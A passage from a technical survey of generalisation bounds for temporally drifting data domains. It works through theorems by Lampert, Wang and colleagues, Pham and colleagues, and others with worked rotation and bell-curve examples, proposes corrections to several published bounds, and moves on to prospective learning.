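However, the method can only reweight data the learner has already seen. If the line has moved from 0 to 14 degrees in steps of 1 degree, the points the line is about to pass keep their old labels in the predicted domain, as they do in a mixture of past domains, so the best line for the predicted domain is still at 14 degrees. Even at 18 degrees per step, the method needs at least twelve source domains before the weighted sum predicts the next domain correctly.

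Lampert also bounds the error of the prediction. Suppose that the true embeddings follow μ_{T+1} = A*μ_T + ε_T, where ε_T is the part of the step that the rule A* doesn't explain. For any function f with norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space, the predicted average of f on the next domain is off by at most

‖A*‖ · ‖μ_T − μ̂_T‖ + ‖A* − A‖ + ‖ε_T‖

More examples from the last domain reduce the first term. More domains, with more examples in each, reduce the second term, provided the method's class of operators contains the true rule. The third term is the next step's departure from the rule, which past data can't reduce. The bound covers only functions that are smooth in the kernel's sense. The 0–1 loss generally isn't one of them, so the bound doesn't directly limit a classifier's error rate.

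Lampert ran simulations with 1,000 examples per step. In the first, the data came from a mixture of two bell curves, with the weight shifting steadily from one towards the other, the kind of drift that *Learning under persistent drift* had analysed. The distance from the prediction to the true next distribution was about 0.01, compared with 0.06 for reusing the last sample. When a single bell curve moved sideways, the distances were 0.14 for the prediction and 0.26 for the last sample. With only ten examples per step, extrapolating was slightly worse than reusing the last sample, at 0.31 against 0.28.

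Lampert then trained classifiers to recognise the manufacturer of cars from the 1970s to the 1990s and tested them on later models. With one set of image features, extrapolation reached 56.2% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for the best alternative. With another set, the gain was only 0.3 points. The method assumes equal time steps and predicts one step ahead.

### Learning how to transfer

Even when no predictor stays good for long, a procedure for adapting old data may keep working. In *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, Pentina and Lampert (2015) treat each domain as a task with its own small training sample. They study *transfer algorithms*, which use the samples from the previous and current tasks to produce a predictor for the current one. They assume that each algorithm's expected error stays the same at every step, including on the next, unseen task, regardless of what happened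 before.

Under this assumption, an algorithm's expected error on the next task is at most its average training error on the past tasks plus terms for complexity and chance. Some of these terms shrink as the number of tasks grows, while others shrink only with more examples per task. The learner can compute every term, so it can choose the algorithm with the lowest bound.

In their toy example, the data rotate by 30 degrees from each task to the next. Each candidate algorithm rotates the previous sample by some fixed angle, adds it to the current sample and trains a linear classifier on both. With 2 to 11 past tasks of ten examples each, choosing the angle by minimising the bound gave an average error of 14.2% on the next task, compared with 15.0% without transfer and 13.5% with the true angle.

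The bound was useful for choosing an angle, but its value was too high to guarantee anything. With 11 tasks and δ = 0.05, one of its terms alone is 1.3, and reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1,750 tasks. The setting is also easier than temporal domain generalisation because the learner gets ten labelled examples from the new task and doesn't have to rely on the rotated data alone.

### The ideal mapping and λ-consistency

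Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Domain Generalization*, prove a bound for the case with no target data. Let M be a *mechanism class*, a set of mappings from domains to domains. Applying a mapping g to the last source domain gives a *synthetic* next domain, g(D_T), which the learner can use for training in place of the unseen D_{T+1}. The prediction error of g at step i is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the synthetic domain and the real one:

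J_i(g) = JS( g(D_{i−1}), D_i )

The *ideal mapping* g* is the member of M whose largest prediction error over all steps is smallest. The sequence of domains is *λ-consistent* if the prediction errors of g* at any two steps differ by at most λ:

| J_i(g*) − J_j(g*) | ≤ λ for all i and j

Both definitions cover the step to the target and the steps between source domains, but neither limits how far a domain moves. Wang and colleagues compare the problem to continuing the series 100, 202, 301. The numbers rise quickly, but it's easy to guess that the next will be about 400.

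### From divergence to risk

To connect the divergence to the risk, Wang and colleagues use a lemma that holds for any two domains D and D′ and any predictor h. For losses between 0 and 1, with natural logarithms in the divergence,

R_D(h) ≤ R_{D′}(h) + √( 2 JS(D, D′) )

The proof uses a standard inequality for two distributions P and Q. For every s > 0, the expected loss under P and the expected loss under Q differ by at most

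KL(Q ‖ P)/s + s/8

This inequality is no help if an event has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P, because KL is then infinite. The proof therefore applies it twice, comparing D and D′ in turn with their even mixture, which gives positive probability to any event that is possible in either domain. The two KL terms add up to 2 JS(D, D′), so the total change in risk is at most 2 JS/s + s/4. Choosing s = √(8 JS) minimises this bound and gives the lemma.

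The lemma bounds the target risk by the risk on the synthetic domain plus a term that depends on J_{T+1}(g*), which the learner can't observe. Here λ-consistency comes in. It implies that J_{T+1}(g*) is at most J_i(g*) + λ for every source step i, and hence at most the average of the source errors plus λ. Call this average J̄. Substituting it into the lemma, and using the fact that the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, gives the theorem for every predictor h:

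R_{T+1}(h) ≤ R_{g*(D_T)}(h) + √(2J̄) + √(2λ)

The published lemma has the last two terms half as large, but this doesn't follow from the proof, and the lemma is false with the smaller terms. Suppose the loss is 1 when a coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, and the chance of heads is 51% in one domain and 49% in the other. The risks differ by 0.02 and the divergence is 0.0002. The corrected lemma allows a difference of 0.02, but the published one allows only 0.01.

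The square roots make a small bound hard to achieve, since λ must be at most 0.005 to add no more than 0.1. Additional source domains don't shrink J̄ or λ and can only help the learner find a good mapping.

### Steady and accelerating turns

At 18 degrees per step, the slow-drift bound has a drift term of 2Δ = 0.2 even with unlimited data from every domain, and this term rises to 1 at a horizon of five steps. If M contains all rotations by a fixed angle, it includes the 18-degree rotation, which turns every domain exactly into the next. J_i(g*) is then zero at every step, and so are J̄ and λ. The synthetic domain is identical to the target, so a predictor that is perfect on one is perfect on the other. The same would be true at 1 or 90 degrees per step.

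A small λ isn't enough by itself. If M contained only the mapping "no change", its prediction error at 18 degrees per step would be 0.069 every time. λ would again be zero, because it measures only how much the ideal mapping's error varies. But J̄ measures the size of that error on the source domains, so √(2J̄) would be 0.37.

The learner still has to find the rotation. *Foresee What You Will Learn* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows one way to do this in a similar example, where the inputs have a bell-shaped distribution around the centre and the boundary turns 12 degrees per step. The method fits a linear classifier to the later domain in each pair of consecutive domains, then looks for a single matrix that moves the earlier inputs so that, for every pair, the later classifier gives them their original labels. Every entry of the resulting matrix was within 0.007 of the true rotation.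 A classifier based on this matrix was right on 94.6% of examples from the next, unseen domain, compared with 59.2% for ERM.

Wang and colleagues built a neural method on their theorem, and it reached 95.0% in a similar test, against 63.9% for ERM. The boundary rotated full circle in thirty steps of 12 degrees, so the target boundary was as close to the first source boundary as to the last. The test therefore required the method to follow the rule, but not to predict a boundary far from all earlier ones.

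Now suppose the line turns further at each step. Over fifteen source domains, it turns by 18 degrees, then 19, up to 31, and the next turn will be 32. No fixed rotation fits every step. The ideal one is 25 degrees, halfway between the smallest and largest turns. It is exact at the middle step and 7 degrees off at both ends of the sequence. Its prediction error ranges from 0 to 0.027, so λ = 0.027.

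The average error on the source steps, J̄, is 0.013. The two extra terms in the bound are 0.16 and 0.23, or 0.40 together, but the classifier trained on the synthetic domain would have an error of only 7/180, or 0.04. If the acceleration had continued through thirty source domains instead of fifteen, λ would have doubled to 0.054. A longer history makes the guarantee worse here because one fixed rotation has to cover a wider range of speeds. Mechanisms that change over time could fit the acceleration exactly, but the learner would have to choose from a larger class.

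### The future inside the assumption

The learner can't compute g* or λ from past data because the definitions of both include the step to the target. Wang and colleagues call λ unobservable.

Suppose that in two worlds the line has turned 18 degrees at each of the fourteen steps between source domains. At the next step, it turns another 18 degrees in the first world and 198 degrees in the second, which is 18 degrees plus a half-turn that swaps all the labels. As before, M contains every fixed rotation.

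In the first world, the ideal mapping is the 18-degree rotation, with λ = 0. In the second, which has turns of both 18 and 198 degrees, a rotation by 108 degrees is ideal because no other rotation has a smaller worst error. It is off by 90 degrees at every step, and because this error is constant, λ is again zero. A learner that fits a rotation to the source domains will choose 18 degrees in both worlds, and its classifier will be right on every input in the first and wrong on every input in the second.

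The theorem still holds in the second world, where √(2J̄) is 0.83 and the learner's classifier has a risk of 0.5 on the synthetic domain, so the bound is 1.33. But calculating this bound requires knowing that the ideal rotation was 108 degrees, while all the data available to the learner suggest 18.

Enlarging the class makes λ even less informative. If M contains every possible mapping and no domain repeats, a single mapping in M takes every domain exactly to its successor, so λ is zero whatever the future domains are.

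*Generalizing across Temporal Domains with Koopman Operators* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem with KL divergence in place of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its mapping is a linear operator that acts on learned features of the inputs, much as Lampert's acts on embeddings. The paper describes λ-consistency as a value that reflects how consistently the environment evolves, rather than as an assumption. Every environment has some λ, but a guarantee requires both J̄ and λ to be small for a mapping that the learner can find.

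Using KL can also make the condition stricter. On the circle, a rotation that is off by even a fraction of a degree assigns zero probability to labels that occur, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

A small change to the theorem puts the whole assumption about the future into one term, λ. The proof never uses the fact that g* is the best mapping, so we can replace g* with the mapping that the learner has fitted to the source domains, and define λ as that mapping's error on the next domain minus its average error so far. With enough data, the learner can then estimate everything in the bound except λ. In the first world, λ is zero. In the second, it is 0.69, the largest possible value, and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. The learner has to assume a limit on λ, just as it has to assume one on the unseen step Δ_{T+1} in the slow-drift bounds.

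### Slow drift and predictable drift

Wang and colleagues make two objections to theories that assume neighbouring domains are close. First, a small rotation can change an image's pixels a great deal, so the distance between domains can be large even when the change is easy to learn. Second, this distance describes only the environment and does not help in designing an algorithm, whereas their theorem motivates learning a mapping.

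The first objection also applies to their own measure. If a mapping rotates images by 14 degrees when the true step is 15, the distributions of synthetic and real images may barely overlap in pixel space, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them can be close to its maximum. Their method avoids this by comparing the domains in a learned representation that can ignore such differences. If the predictor uses only that representation, keeping the domains close in it is enough to control the predictor's risk.

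Once the mechanism class M is fixed, neither slow drift nor λ-consistency implies the other. The steady 18-degree turn is fast, but a rotation in the class predicts it perfectly. Now suppose the line moves from 1 degree to 61 in steps of 1 degree, and M contains only a mapping that doubles the line's angle. This mapping correctly predicts 2 degrees at the first step, but at the last step it predicts 120 degrees instead of 61, so λ is 0.23 even though the drift is slow. If M also contained "no change", which is off by only 1 degree at each step, λ would be small, because the ideal mapping's worst error can't exceed that of any other mapping in the class.

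Even when slow drift makes λ small, the slow-drift bound can be much tighter. The table compares the two bounds for several ways of turning, assuming M contains all fixed rotations and each domain has unlimited data. The last column also assumes a classifier that makes no errors on the synthetic domain, which requires knowing the ideal rotation.

| How the line turns | Slow-drift term 2Δ | Ideal rotation | λ | √(2J̄) + √(2λ) |
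|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree at every step | 0.011 | 1 degree | 0 | 0 |
| 18 degrees at every step | 0.2 | 18 degrees | 0 | 0 |
| 1 degree, left or right at random | 0.011 | 0 degrees | 0 | 0.088 |
| 18, 19, …, 32 degrees | 0.36 | 25 degrees | 0.027 | 0.40 |
| 18 degrees fourteen times, then 198 | 1.8 | 108 degrees | 0 | 0.83 |

The mapping removes the drift term when the rotation is a steady 18 degrees. When the direction is random, however, no fixed rotation does better than assuming no change, and converting the divergence into risk makes the bound eight times larger than the slow-drift term.

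A good mapping helps more as the horizon grows. Wang and colleagues' theorem covers only the next domain, but the learner can apply a rotation repeatedly to reach later ones. If it estimates the 18-degree rotation to within 0.2 degrees, its line moves away from the true one by at most 0.2 degrees per step, and its error stays below 0.1 for almost 90 steps, whereas a frozen classifier is at chance after five. The error of the extrapolated line still grows in proportion to the horizon, but the rate depends on the error in the learned rule, not on the speed of the drift.

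## How does the choice of hypothesis classes limit the guarantee?

The rule "turn one degree more than last time" can follow a line that turns by a larger angle at each step, which no fixed rotation can do. Pham and colleagues prove an error bound for rules of this kind. The bound depends on two classes that the learner picks in advance, the predictors H and the mechanisms M.

### Mechanisms that change over time

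In their model, a mapping m_t takes every example from D_t to a new input and label, and the resulting examples have exactly the distribution D_{t+1}. A *mechanism* m generates the sequence of mappings m₁, m₂, …, each of which may depend on the earlier ones. This is more general than λ-consistency, which evaluates the same mapping on every step.

One of their synthetic datasets, Circle-Hard, shows why this matters. Its inputs form a cloud of points whose centre moves along a circle, by 1 degree at the first step, 2 at the second, 3 at the third and so on. Any fixed rotation is wrong at nearly every step, but a rule that adds one degree to the previous rotation generates all the mappings.

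Assuming that some mechanism exists rules out almost nothing. If the inputs are continuous, some mapping always takes one domain to another, however different they are. Two worlds with the same past and opposite futures therefore both have a mechanism, so any restriction on the future has to come from the class M.

### Source mismatch and non-stationary complexity

To judge a mechanism m, we apply its mappings to the real domains, one step at a time. This gives a synthetic version of each domain, m_{t−1}(D_{t−1}), to compare with the real D_t. The *mismatch* at time t is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

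d_t(m) = √JS( D_t, m_{t−1}(D_{t−1}) )

With natural logarithms, the mismatch d_t(m) lies between 0 and √(ln 2), about 0.83. It is defined as zero for the first domain, which has no predecessor. The *source mismatch* D_src(m) is the average of d_t(m) over the T source domains, and the *target mismatch* D_tgt(m) is the average over the K target domains.

A mechanism m also gives a predictor h_t for each domain D_t, which is the best predictor in H for the synthetic version of D_t. Let R_src(m) and R_tgt(m) be the average risks of these predictors on the real source domains and the real target domains, respectively.

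Pham and colleagues define two kinds of *non-stationary complexity*:

Φ(M) = max over m in M of [ D_tgt(m) − D_src(m) ]

Φ(M,H) = max over m in M of [ R_tgt(m) − R_src(m) ]

Φ(M) is the largest amount by which any mechanism in the class does worse at predicting the target domains than the source domains. Φ(M,H) is the same quantity for the risk of the resulting predictors. Both are modelled on the discrepancy of Mohri and Muñoz Medina, which is also a maximum over a class.

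### The bound and its proof

In practice, the learner applies m to its datasets instead of the unknown domains and uses ERM on the results. Let R̂ be the average training loss of these predictors on the synthetic source datasets. For losses between 0 and 1, the proof gives the following bound with probability at least 1 − δ:

average target risk ≤ R̂ + 5√2 D_src(m) + 2√2 Φ(M) + Φ(M,H) + 6B/√n + 3 √( ln((T+K)/δ) / 2n )

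Here n is the number of examples per domain, and B is a constant for which the Rademacher complexity of H is at most B/√n. The last two terms account for sampling error and shrink as n grows. The other terms shrink with n only if more data helps the learner find a better mechanism.

The proof uses the corrected lemma from the discussion of λ-consistency. By that lemma, moving a predictor from one domain to another raises its risk by at most √2 times the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two domains.

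1. On each target domain, the proof compares the predictor that ERM picks with h_t, the best predictor for the synthetic domain. It moves from the real domain to the synthetic one, where ERM's choice is nearly as good as h_t, and then back again. Each move costs √2 d_t(m), so the average cost is 2√2 D_tgt(m) plus sampling error.
2. The proof replaces target quantities with source quantities. By definition, R_tgt(m) is at most R_src(m) + Φ(M,H), and D_tgt(m) is at most D_src(m) + Φ(M).
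3. On the source domains, the proof relates R_src(m) to the training loss R̂. This costs another 3√2 D_src(m) plus sampling error, which brings the total coefficient of D_src(m) to 5√2.

Step 3 moves between the real and synthetic domains three times when once is enough, so the coefficient 5√2 could be 3√2. Step 2 is the only one that concerns the future, and it holds by definition. The bound therefore reduces the question of whether the future resembles the past to two numbers, which must be shown separately to be small.

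The published theorem is false because it swaps the coefficients of Φ(M) and Φ(M,H). Suppose M contains only the true mechanism, and label noise makes the best predictor wrong on 30% of examples in every source domain but only 10% in the target domains. Then D_src(m) and Φ(M) are zero, and Φ(M,H) is −0.2. With unlimited data, the coefficients in the proof give a bound of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which equals the target error rate. The published coefficients give 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.27, but an error rate cannot be negative.

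### Four bell curves

An example shows how the size of M affects the bound. It ignores labels and has four source domains, whose inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and means 0, 1, 2 and 3. The next domain's mean will be 4, but the learner doesn't know this. Each mechanism shifts the inputs at each step, and the classes differ in how the shift may vary over time.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two such curves has no simple formula, but Nielsen and Okamura (2022) show in *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family* that it depends only on the distance between the means and always increases with that distance. Numerical integration gives a mismatch of 0.33 when the means are 1 apart, 0.58 when they are 2 apart, 0.73 for 3 and 0.80 for 4.

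| Shifts allowed in M | Lowest source mismatch | Best fit's prediction for the next mean | Φ(M) | Standard deviation of the prediction, 100 examples per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| the same at every step | 0 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| linear in time | 0 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| quadratic in time | 0 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| cubic in time | 0 | any number | 0.83 | no limit |

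If M allows no shift, the class is too small. The mean is off by 1 at each of the three transitions, so the source mismatch is ¾ × 0.33 = 0.25. Multiplied by 5√2, this adds 1.8 to the bound, making the bound useless because the risk can't exceed 1.

Constant shifts solve this because a shift of 1 fits all three transitions, which reduces the source mismatch to zero. Φ(M) is 0.21 only because the average over source domains includes the first one, which always has zero mismatch. A badly wrong shift has a mismatch of nearly 0.83 at every transition, so its average over the four source domains is only ¾ of its target mismatch. With T source domains, Φ(M) would be 0.83/T. Averaging over the transitions alone would make it zero.

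Cubic shifts also fit the past perfectly, but in infinitely many ways. For any number c, the shift from domain t to domain t + 1 can be

1 + c (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

This equals 1 at t = 1, 2 and 3, whatever c is. At t = 4 it equals 1 + 6c, which can be any number. Some mechanisms in the class therefore have zero source mismatch and a target mismatch as close to 0.83 as we like. Φ(M) is at its maximum and adds 2.4 to the bound. More examples from the four source domains can't help, because these mechanisms already fit them exactly.

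Labels don't change this. Suppose an example is positive when its input is above the mean of its domain, and H contains every threshold. Then Φ(M,H) is 0.125 for constant shifts and 0.5 for cubic ones. Some cubic mechanisms put the threshold so far out that the predictor does no better than chance.

For linear and quadratic shifts, Φ(M) is larger than it needs to be. The only quadratic that fits all three transitions is the constant 1, so a learner with perfect knowledge of the source domains would predict the next mean correctly. Φ(M) is still 0.70 because the maximum includes quadratics that fit the past less well and predict the next mean badly. The proof needs the inequality only for the mechanism the learner chooses. If the learner always chose one with zero source mismatch, we could restrict the maximum to such mechanisms, and Φ(M) would be zero for constant, linear and quadratic shifts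 and 0.83 for cubic ones.

With finite data, the learner can't identify those mechanisms exactly, and a larger class magnifies its errors. The last column of the table shows this for a learner that fits the shifts to the sample means by least squares. With 100 examples per domain, each sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.1. The prediction for the next mean has a standard deviation of 0.14 with constant shifts, but 0.83 with quadratic ones. The learner would need about 37 times as much data to reduce the standard deviation of the quadratic prediction to 0.14.

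One practical check is to fit several mechanisms and compare their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when separately learned models of how an environment will change disagree, they may be extrapolating beyond the data. Several cubic fits would disagree widely about the next mean. But mechanisms can also agree and be wrong. Every constant shift that fits the four bell curves predicts a mean of 4, even if the real one turns out to be 10.

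### A small class is still an assumption

If the next mean is 10, the constant shift of 1 has zero source mismatch and a target mismatch of 0.83, so Φ(M) is as large as it is for cubic shifts. The two complexities therefore depend on the future domains as well as on M and H, although Pham and colleagues describe them as fixed once the learner has chosen M and H. Φ(M) is at its maximum for cubic shifts whatever happens next, but for constant shifts it is small only if the drift continues at a nearly constant rate.

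This improves on λ-consistency in one respect. In the earlier example, a line turns 18 degrees fourteen times, and then either 18 degrees again or 198. With M containing all fixed rotations, λ was zero in both worlds. Φ(M) is 0.06 in the first world and 0.83 in the second, and Φ(M,H) is 0.07 and 1. The complexities are larger in the second world because they take into account every mechanism in the class, including the 18-degree rotation that the learner would choose. However, the bound is looser in the first world, where it is 0.22 even with unlimited data, while the bound based on λ was zero. As with λ, the learner can't tell from past data which world it is in.

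Choosing H involves a similar compromise. If H contained only the two constant predictors, Φ(M,H) would be zero for the turning line, just as the discrepancy was, but the training loss would be 0.5 and the bound could never fall below 0.5. If H contains all lines through the centre, the training loss can be zero, but Φ(M,H) depends on how well the mechanisms predict the next line. A richer H also has a larger B and needs more data per domain.

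### Learning the mechanism from the same data

The learner has to fit m to its source datasets, and then it uses m to turn the same datasets into training data. Pham and colleagues argue that the bound still holds when m depends on the data, because the sampling terms in the proof concern only H.

This argument has a gap. For the line that turns a steady 18 degrees, M could consist of the mechanisms that rotate all points by 18 degrees but also flip the labels at some finite set of points. A finite set of points on a circle has probability zero, so each mechanism produces the next domain exactly, and D_src(m), Φ(M) and Φ(M,H) are all zero. But the learner could choose the mechanism that flips the labels of exactly its own training examples. ERM would then fit the synthetic datasets perfectly with a line pointing the wrong way. With enough data the bound is close to zero, yet the classifier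 is wrong on nearly every input in the next domain.

The example is contrived, but a large neural network might memorise its training examples in a milder way. The simplest fix is to fit the mechanism on half of each dataset and generate the synthetic data from the other half. The second half is then independent of m, so the proof holds, but the sampling terms grow by a factor of √2. If M is finite, we can also make the bound hold for all its mechanisms at once by multiplying T + K inside the logarithm by the number of mechanisms. For 360 rotations by whole degrees, with 1,000 examples per domain, T + K = 20 and δ = 0.05, this raises the last term from 0.16 to 0.23.

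For infinite classes, the bound needs a term for the richness of M. In a related setting, *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) bounds the error of a learned environment model by its training error plus such a term, the Rademacher complexity of the class of models. Pham and colleagues' theorem includes a richness term for H but not for M.

### Matching labels, then inputs

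The theorem suggests looking for the mechanism with the lowest source mismatch. This mismatch is measured between joint distributions of inputs and labels, which are hard to match directly, so Pham and colleagues split the problem into two parts.

First, the learner reweights the examples from D_{t−1} so that each label is as common as in D_t. The weight for label y is

w_y = P_t(y) / P_{t−1}(y)

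It then looks for a mapping that changes only the inputs. Once the label frequencies agree, the divergence between the real and synthetic domains is exactly the average of the divergences within each label:

JS( D_t, synthetic D_t ) = Σ_y P_t(y) · JS( inputs with label y in D_t, mapped inputs with label y )

The learner can therefore compare sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy. Suppose a disease rises from 10% to 50% of patients while its symptoms stay the same. Without reweighting, a mapping that leaves every input unchanged has a mismatch of 0.32. If the learner gives sick patients a weight of 5 and healthy ones a weight of 0.56, the mismatch is zero and the inputs need no mapping.

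Reweighting works between source domains, where the learner can count the labels. For the step from D_T to D_{T+1}, the learner would need the label frequencies of a domain it hasn't seen. To forecast label shift, it therefore needs a separate assumption, either that the frequencies will stay the same or that they will follow some trend. The weights are also undefined for any label absent from the earlier domain.

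Mapping one distribution of images to another is still difficult because an image has thousands of pixels. Pham and colleagues therefore compare domains in a learned *representation*, a shorter list of features that a network computes from each input. For each pair of consecutive domains, the learner fits two networks, one for the reweighted earlier domain and one for the later domain, so that the features within each label have nearly the same distribution in both. The classifiers then take only these features as input.

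The two networks replace the mapping, and the classes of networks the learner considers replace M. For n examples per domain, Pham and colleagues show that the expected divergence between the fitted representations exceeds the lowest achievable divergence by an amount of order 1/√n. The constant grows with the number and range of the networks' parameters. This result covers only the source domains.

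The learner needs a low training loss as well as a good match between representations. Two networks that send every input to the same point match perfectly, but no classifier can use their features. Keeping the training loss low rules out representations that discard the information needed to predict the labels.

A single representation that matches all domains at once also works poorly when the target lies beyond them. Pham and colleagues tested DANN, a method of this kind, on rotated digits, leaving out one angle at a time. Accuracy was again lowest at the end angles, at 51% and 54%, compared with 59% to 70% for the three angles in between. Their own algorithm, AIRL, matches only consecutive domains and lets the classifier change over time.

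### When predictions become inputs

For a horizon of one step, the synthetic target domain is m_T(D_T), and the learner has data from D_T. For longer horizons, the theorem defines the next synthetic domain as m_{T+1}(D_{T+1}), which starts from the real D_{T+1}, a domain the learner has no data from. As written, the theorem applies to a learner that receives each target dataset before predicting the next domain, not to one that stops collecting data at time T.

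Such a learner has to *roll the mechanism forward* by applying m_T to its last dataset, then m_{T+1} to the result, and so on. Any error in one synthetic domain carries over to the next.

Two properties of the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence limit the damage. *MLDGG* (2024), a paper on domain generalisation for graphs, uses both in a proof. The square root obeys the triangle inequality, and it can't increase when the same mapping acts on both distributions. Let r_k be the mismatch between the real D_{T+k} and the version that the learner reaches by rolling forward k steps. To go from the real domain to the rolled-forward one, we can pass through m_{T+k−1}(D_{T+k−1}), the synthetic domain in the theorem. The distance to that domain is d_{T+k}(m). From there on, the same mapping acts on both the real and the rolled-forward version of D_{T+k−1}, so the remaining distance is at most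 r_{k−1}. Therefore

r_k ≤ d_{T+1}(m) + d_{T+2}(m) + … + d_{T+k}(m)

The mismatch after several steps is at most the sum of the one-step mismatches. In the bell-curve example, suppose the learner estimates the shift as 1.1 instead of 1, which gives a one-step mismatch of 0.035. After five steps, the predicted mean is off by 0.5 and the mismatch is 0.174, almost exactly five times as large. The average mismatch over the five steps is about 0.105, three times the figure the theorem uses. Multiplied by 2√2, it adds 0.30 to the bound instead of 0.10. To cover this learner, the definitions of D_tgt, R_tgt and both complexities would have to use the rolled-forward domains.

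The same problem is familiar in *model-based reinforcement learning*, where a program learns to predict how its environment will change and plans ahead by feeding its predictions back into the model. Asadi, Misra and Littman analyse it in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Asadi and colleagues (2018) measure errors with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move. If the model's one-step error is at most ε, then its error after k steps is at most

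ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^{k−1})

L is a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a mapping can stretch the distance between two points. The bound uses the smaller of the constants for the model and the real environment. The proof splits the error in the same way as above, except that each mapping can multiply the error in its input by up to L.

| Lipschitz constant L | Bound after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
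|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 2.6 |

If L is below 1, the error levels off, here at 0.5. If L is above 1, the error can grow exponentially. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for linear mappings without randomness. The Jensen-Shannon mismatch avoids this exponential growth because stretching two distributions by the same amount doesn't make them easier to tell apart. But its one-step values can still rise as the domain moves away from the data. For example, if a fitted mapping multiplies every input by 1.01 before adding the correct shift, the predicted mean is off by 0.03 when the input mean is 3 and by 1 when it is 100.

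When the error at each step grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, the total error grows with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this mainly to fitting a model with no constraints on its form, and describes one remedy as limiting the Lipschitz constant, which again restricts the class of mechanisms.

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem* instead learns a separate model for each number of steps, so that no prediction becomes an input. In temporal domain generalisation, this leaves fewer examples for learning changes over more steps. Fifteen source domains contain fourteen pairs one step apart, but only ten pairs five steps apart.

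### Small and large classes in neural networks

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail in some non-stationary environments because it relies on the chosen classes of representation networks. They advise designing M and H with small complexities, but have no effective way to estimate these from finite data.

An experiment by Cai and colleagues in 2026 shows a similar trade-off, though they didn't calculate Φ. They adapted a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, to classify the points in their test with the two rotating crescents. The two methods they compared in detail both train a small *adapter*, a set of extra weights added to the pretrained ones. The older method, Koodos, learns how the entire adapter changes over time, which takes about 466 million trainable parameters. Their own method, LoTiC, keeps most of the adapter the same for all domains and lets only a small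 square matrix change, which takes about 226,000.

Both methods fitted the fifteen source domains equally well, and both were accurate on the next domain. After that, Koodos's boundary stopped rotating, while LoTiC's continued to rotate correctly through all five target domains. Average error on those domains was 11.9% for Koodos and 0.6% for LoTiC. Neither the fit to past domains nor the accuracy one step ahead showed which learned mechanism would keep working.

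The methods' hypothesis classes differ in form as well as size. LoTiC's small class is also well suited to this test because its matrix follows a fixed linear rule in continuous time, which can represent a steady rotation exactly.

Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in yearbook portraits, where nobody knows the true mechanism. They trained on portraits from 1930 to 1969 and tested on later ones. An adapter that didn't change over time had an error of 13.8%. Letting its large matrices evolve raised the error to between 33% and 52%, while letting only the small matrix evolve lowered it to 9.3%. Other rules for evolving the small matrix gave higher errors than this, 11.5% when a network computed the matrix directly from the date and 12.9% when a recurrent network generated it from its earlier values.

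## Can a learner be guaranteed to do well over the whole future?

The bounds so far cover the next domain or a fixed number of later ones, and most of them get worse as the horizon grows. *Prospective learning* instead aims to predict well on average over the entire future, using data up to time t. The Future Learning Collective proposed it in *Prospective Learning* (2022). In one of their tests, two tasks with opposite labels alternated every 500 steps. A learner that kept adjusting to the latest example made a burst of errors after every switch, no matter how many times the tasks had switched before. A second paper with the same title, by De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), added theorems and larger experiments.

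### A predictor for every future time

The data come from a *stochastic process*, a random sequence in which each example may depend on the time and on earlier examples. One example (x_t, y_t) arrives at each time step. The learner uses the examples up to time t to output an infinite sequence of predictors h = (h₁, h₂, …), one for each time step, so the hypothesis class H is a set of sequences. In practice, a single function that takes the time as an extra input can represent such a sequence.

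The loss of h over the future is its long-run average:

L_t(h) = limsup as τ → ∞ of (1/τ) Σ (loss of h_s on example s), summed over s = t+1, …, t+τ

The limsup is the highest level the running average keeps returning to, and it is needed because the average may never converge. The *prospective risk* R_t(h) is the expected value of L_t(h), given the data seen so far. The *prospective Bayes risk* R*_t is the lowest risk achievable from the same data, even with full knowledge of the process.

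A family of processes is *strongly learnable* if some learner eventually gets close to this optimum on all of them. For every ε and δ, there must be a time after which the learner's risk is within ε of R*_t with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever process in the family produced the data. *Weak learnability* requires only that the learner eventually beats chance by some fixed margin.

### Labels that alternate

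In the simplest example from De Silva and colleagues, the learner observes only the label, which is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times. A learner that ignores time must make the same prediction at every step. If it always predicts 1, its error is 0.8 at odd times and 0.2 at even times, an average of 0.5. Always predicting 0 gives the same average. A learner that predicts 0 at odd times and 1 at even times has an error of 0.2, the best possible.

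The learner needs few examples to find this rule. If it knows that the two probabilities sum to 1, it can reverse the labels from even times and take a majority vote over all the labels. After ten labels, its expected error is 0.21, compared with 0.23 if it has to estimate the two probabilities separately.

A learner that ignores time can also fail partially. Suppose three inputs are equally likely and only one changes its label at every step. A fixed predictor can learn the other two but is wrong half the time on the third, so its error is 1/6. (The published proof gives 1/3 because it omits a factor of one half.) This process is weakly but not strongly learnable without time. De Silva and colleagues leave open whether weak and strong learnability coincide when the learner can use time.

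The line that turns 18 degrees per step is a similar problem with a cycle of twenty steps. Every fixed line has an average error of 0.5 over a full turn. A learner given the cycle length can fit a separate line to each of the twenty positions. After 2,000 steps, it has 100 noise-free examples for each position, and if it picks the middle of the range of lines that fit them, its expected error is about 0.005 at every future step.

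### The theorem on prospective ERM

*Prospective ERM* chooses a sequence of predictors by its past performance. In its simple form, it picks the h in a class H_t for which

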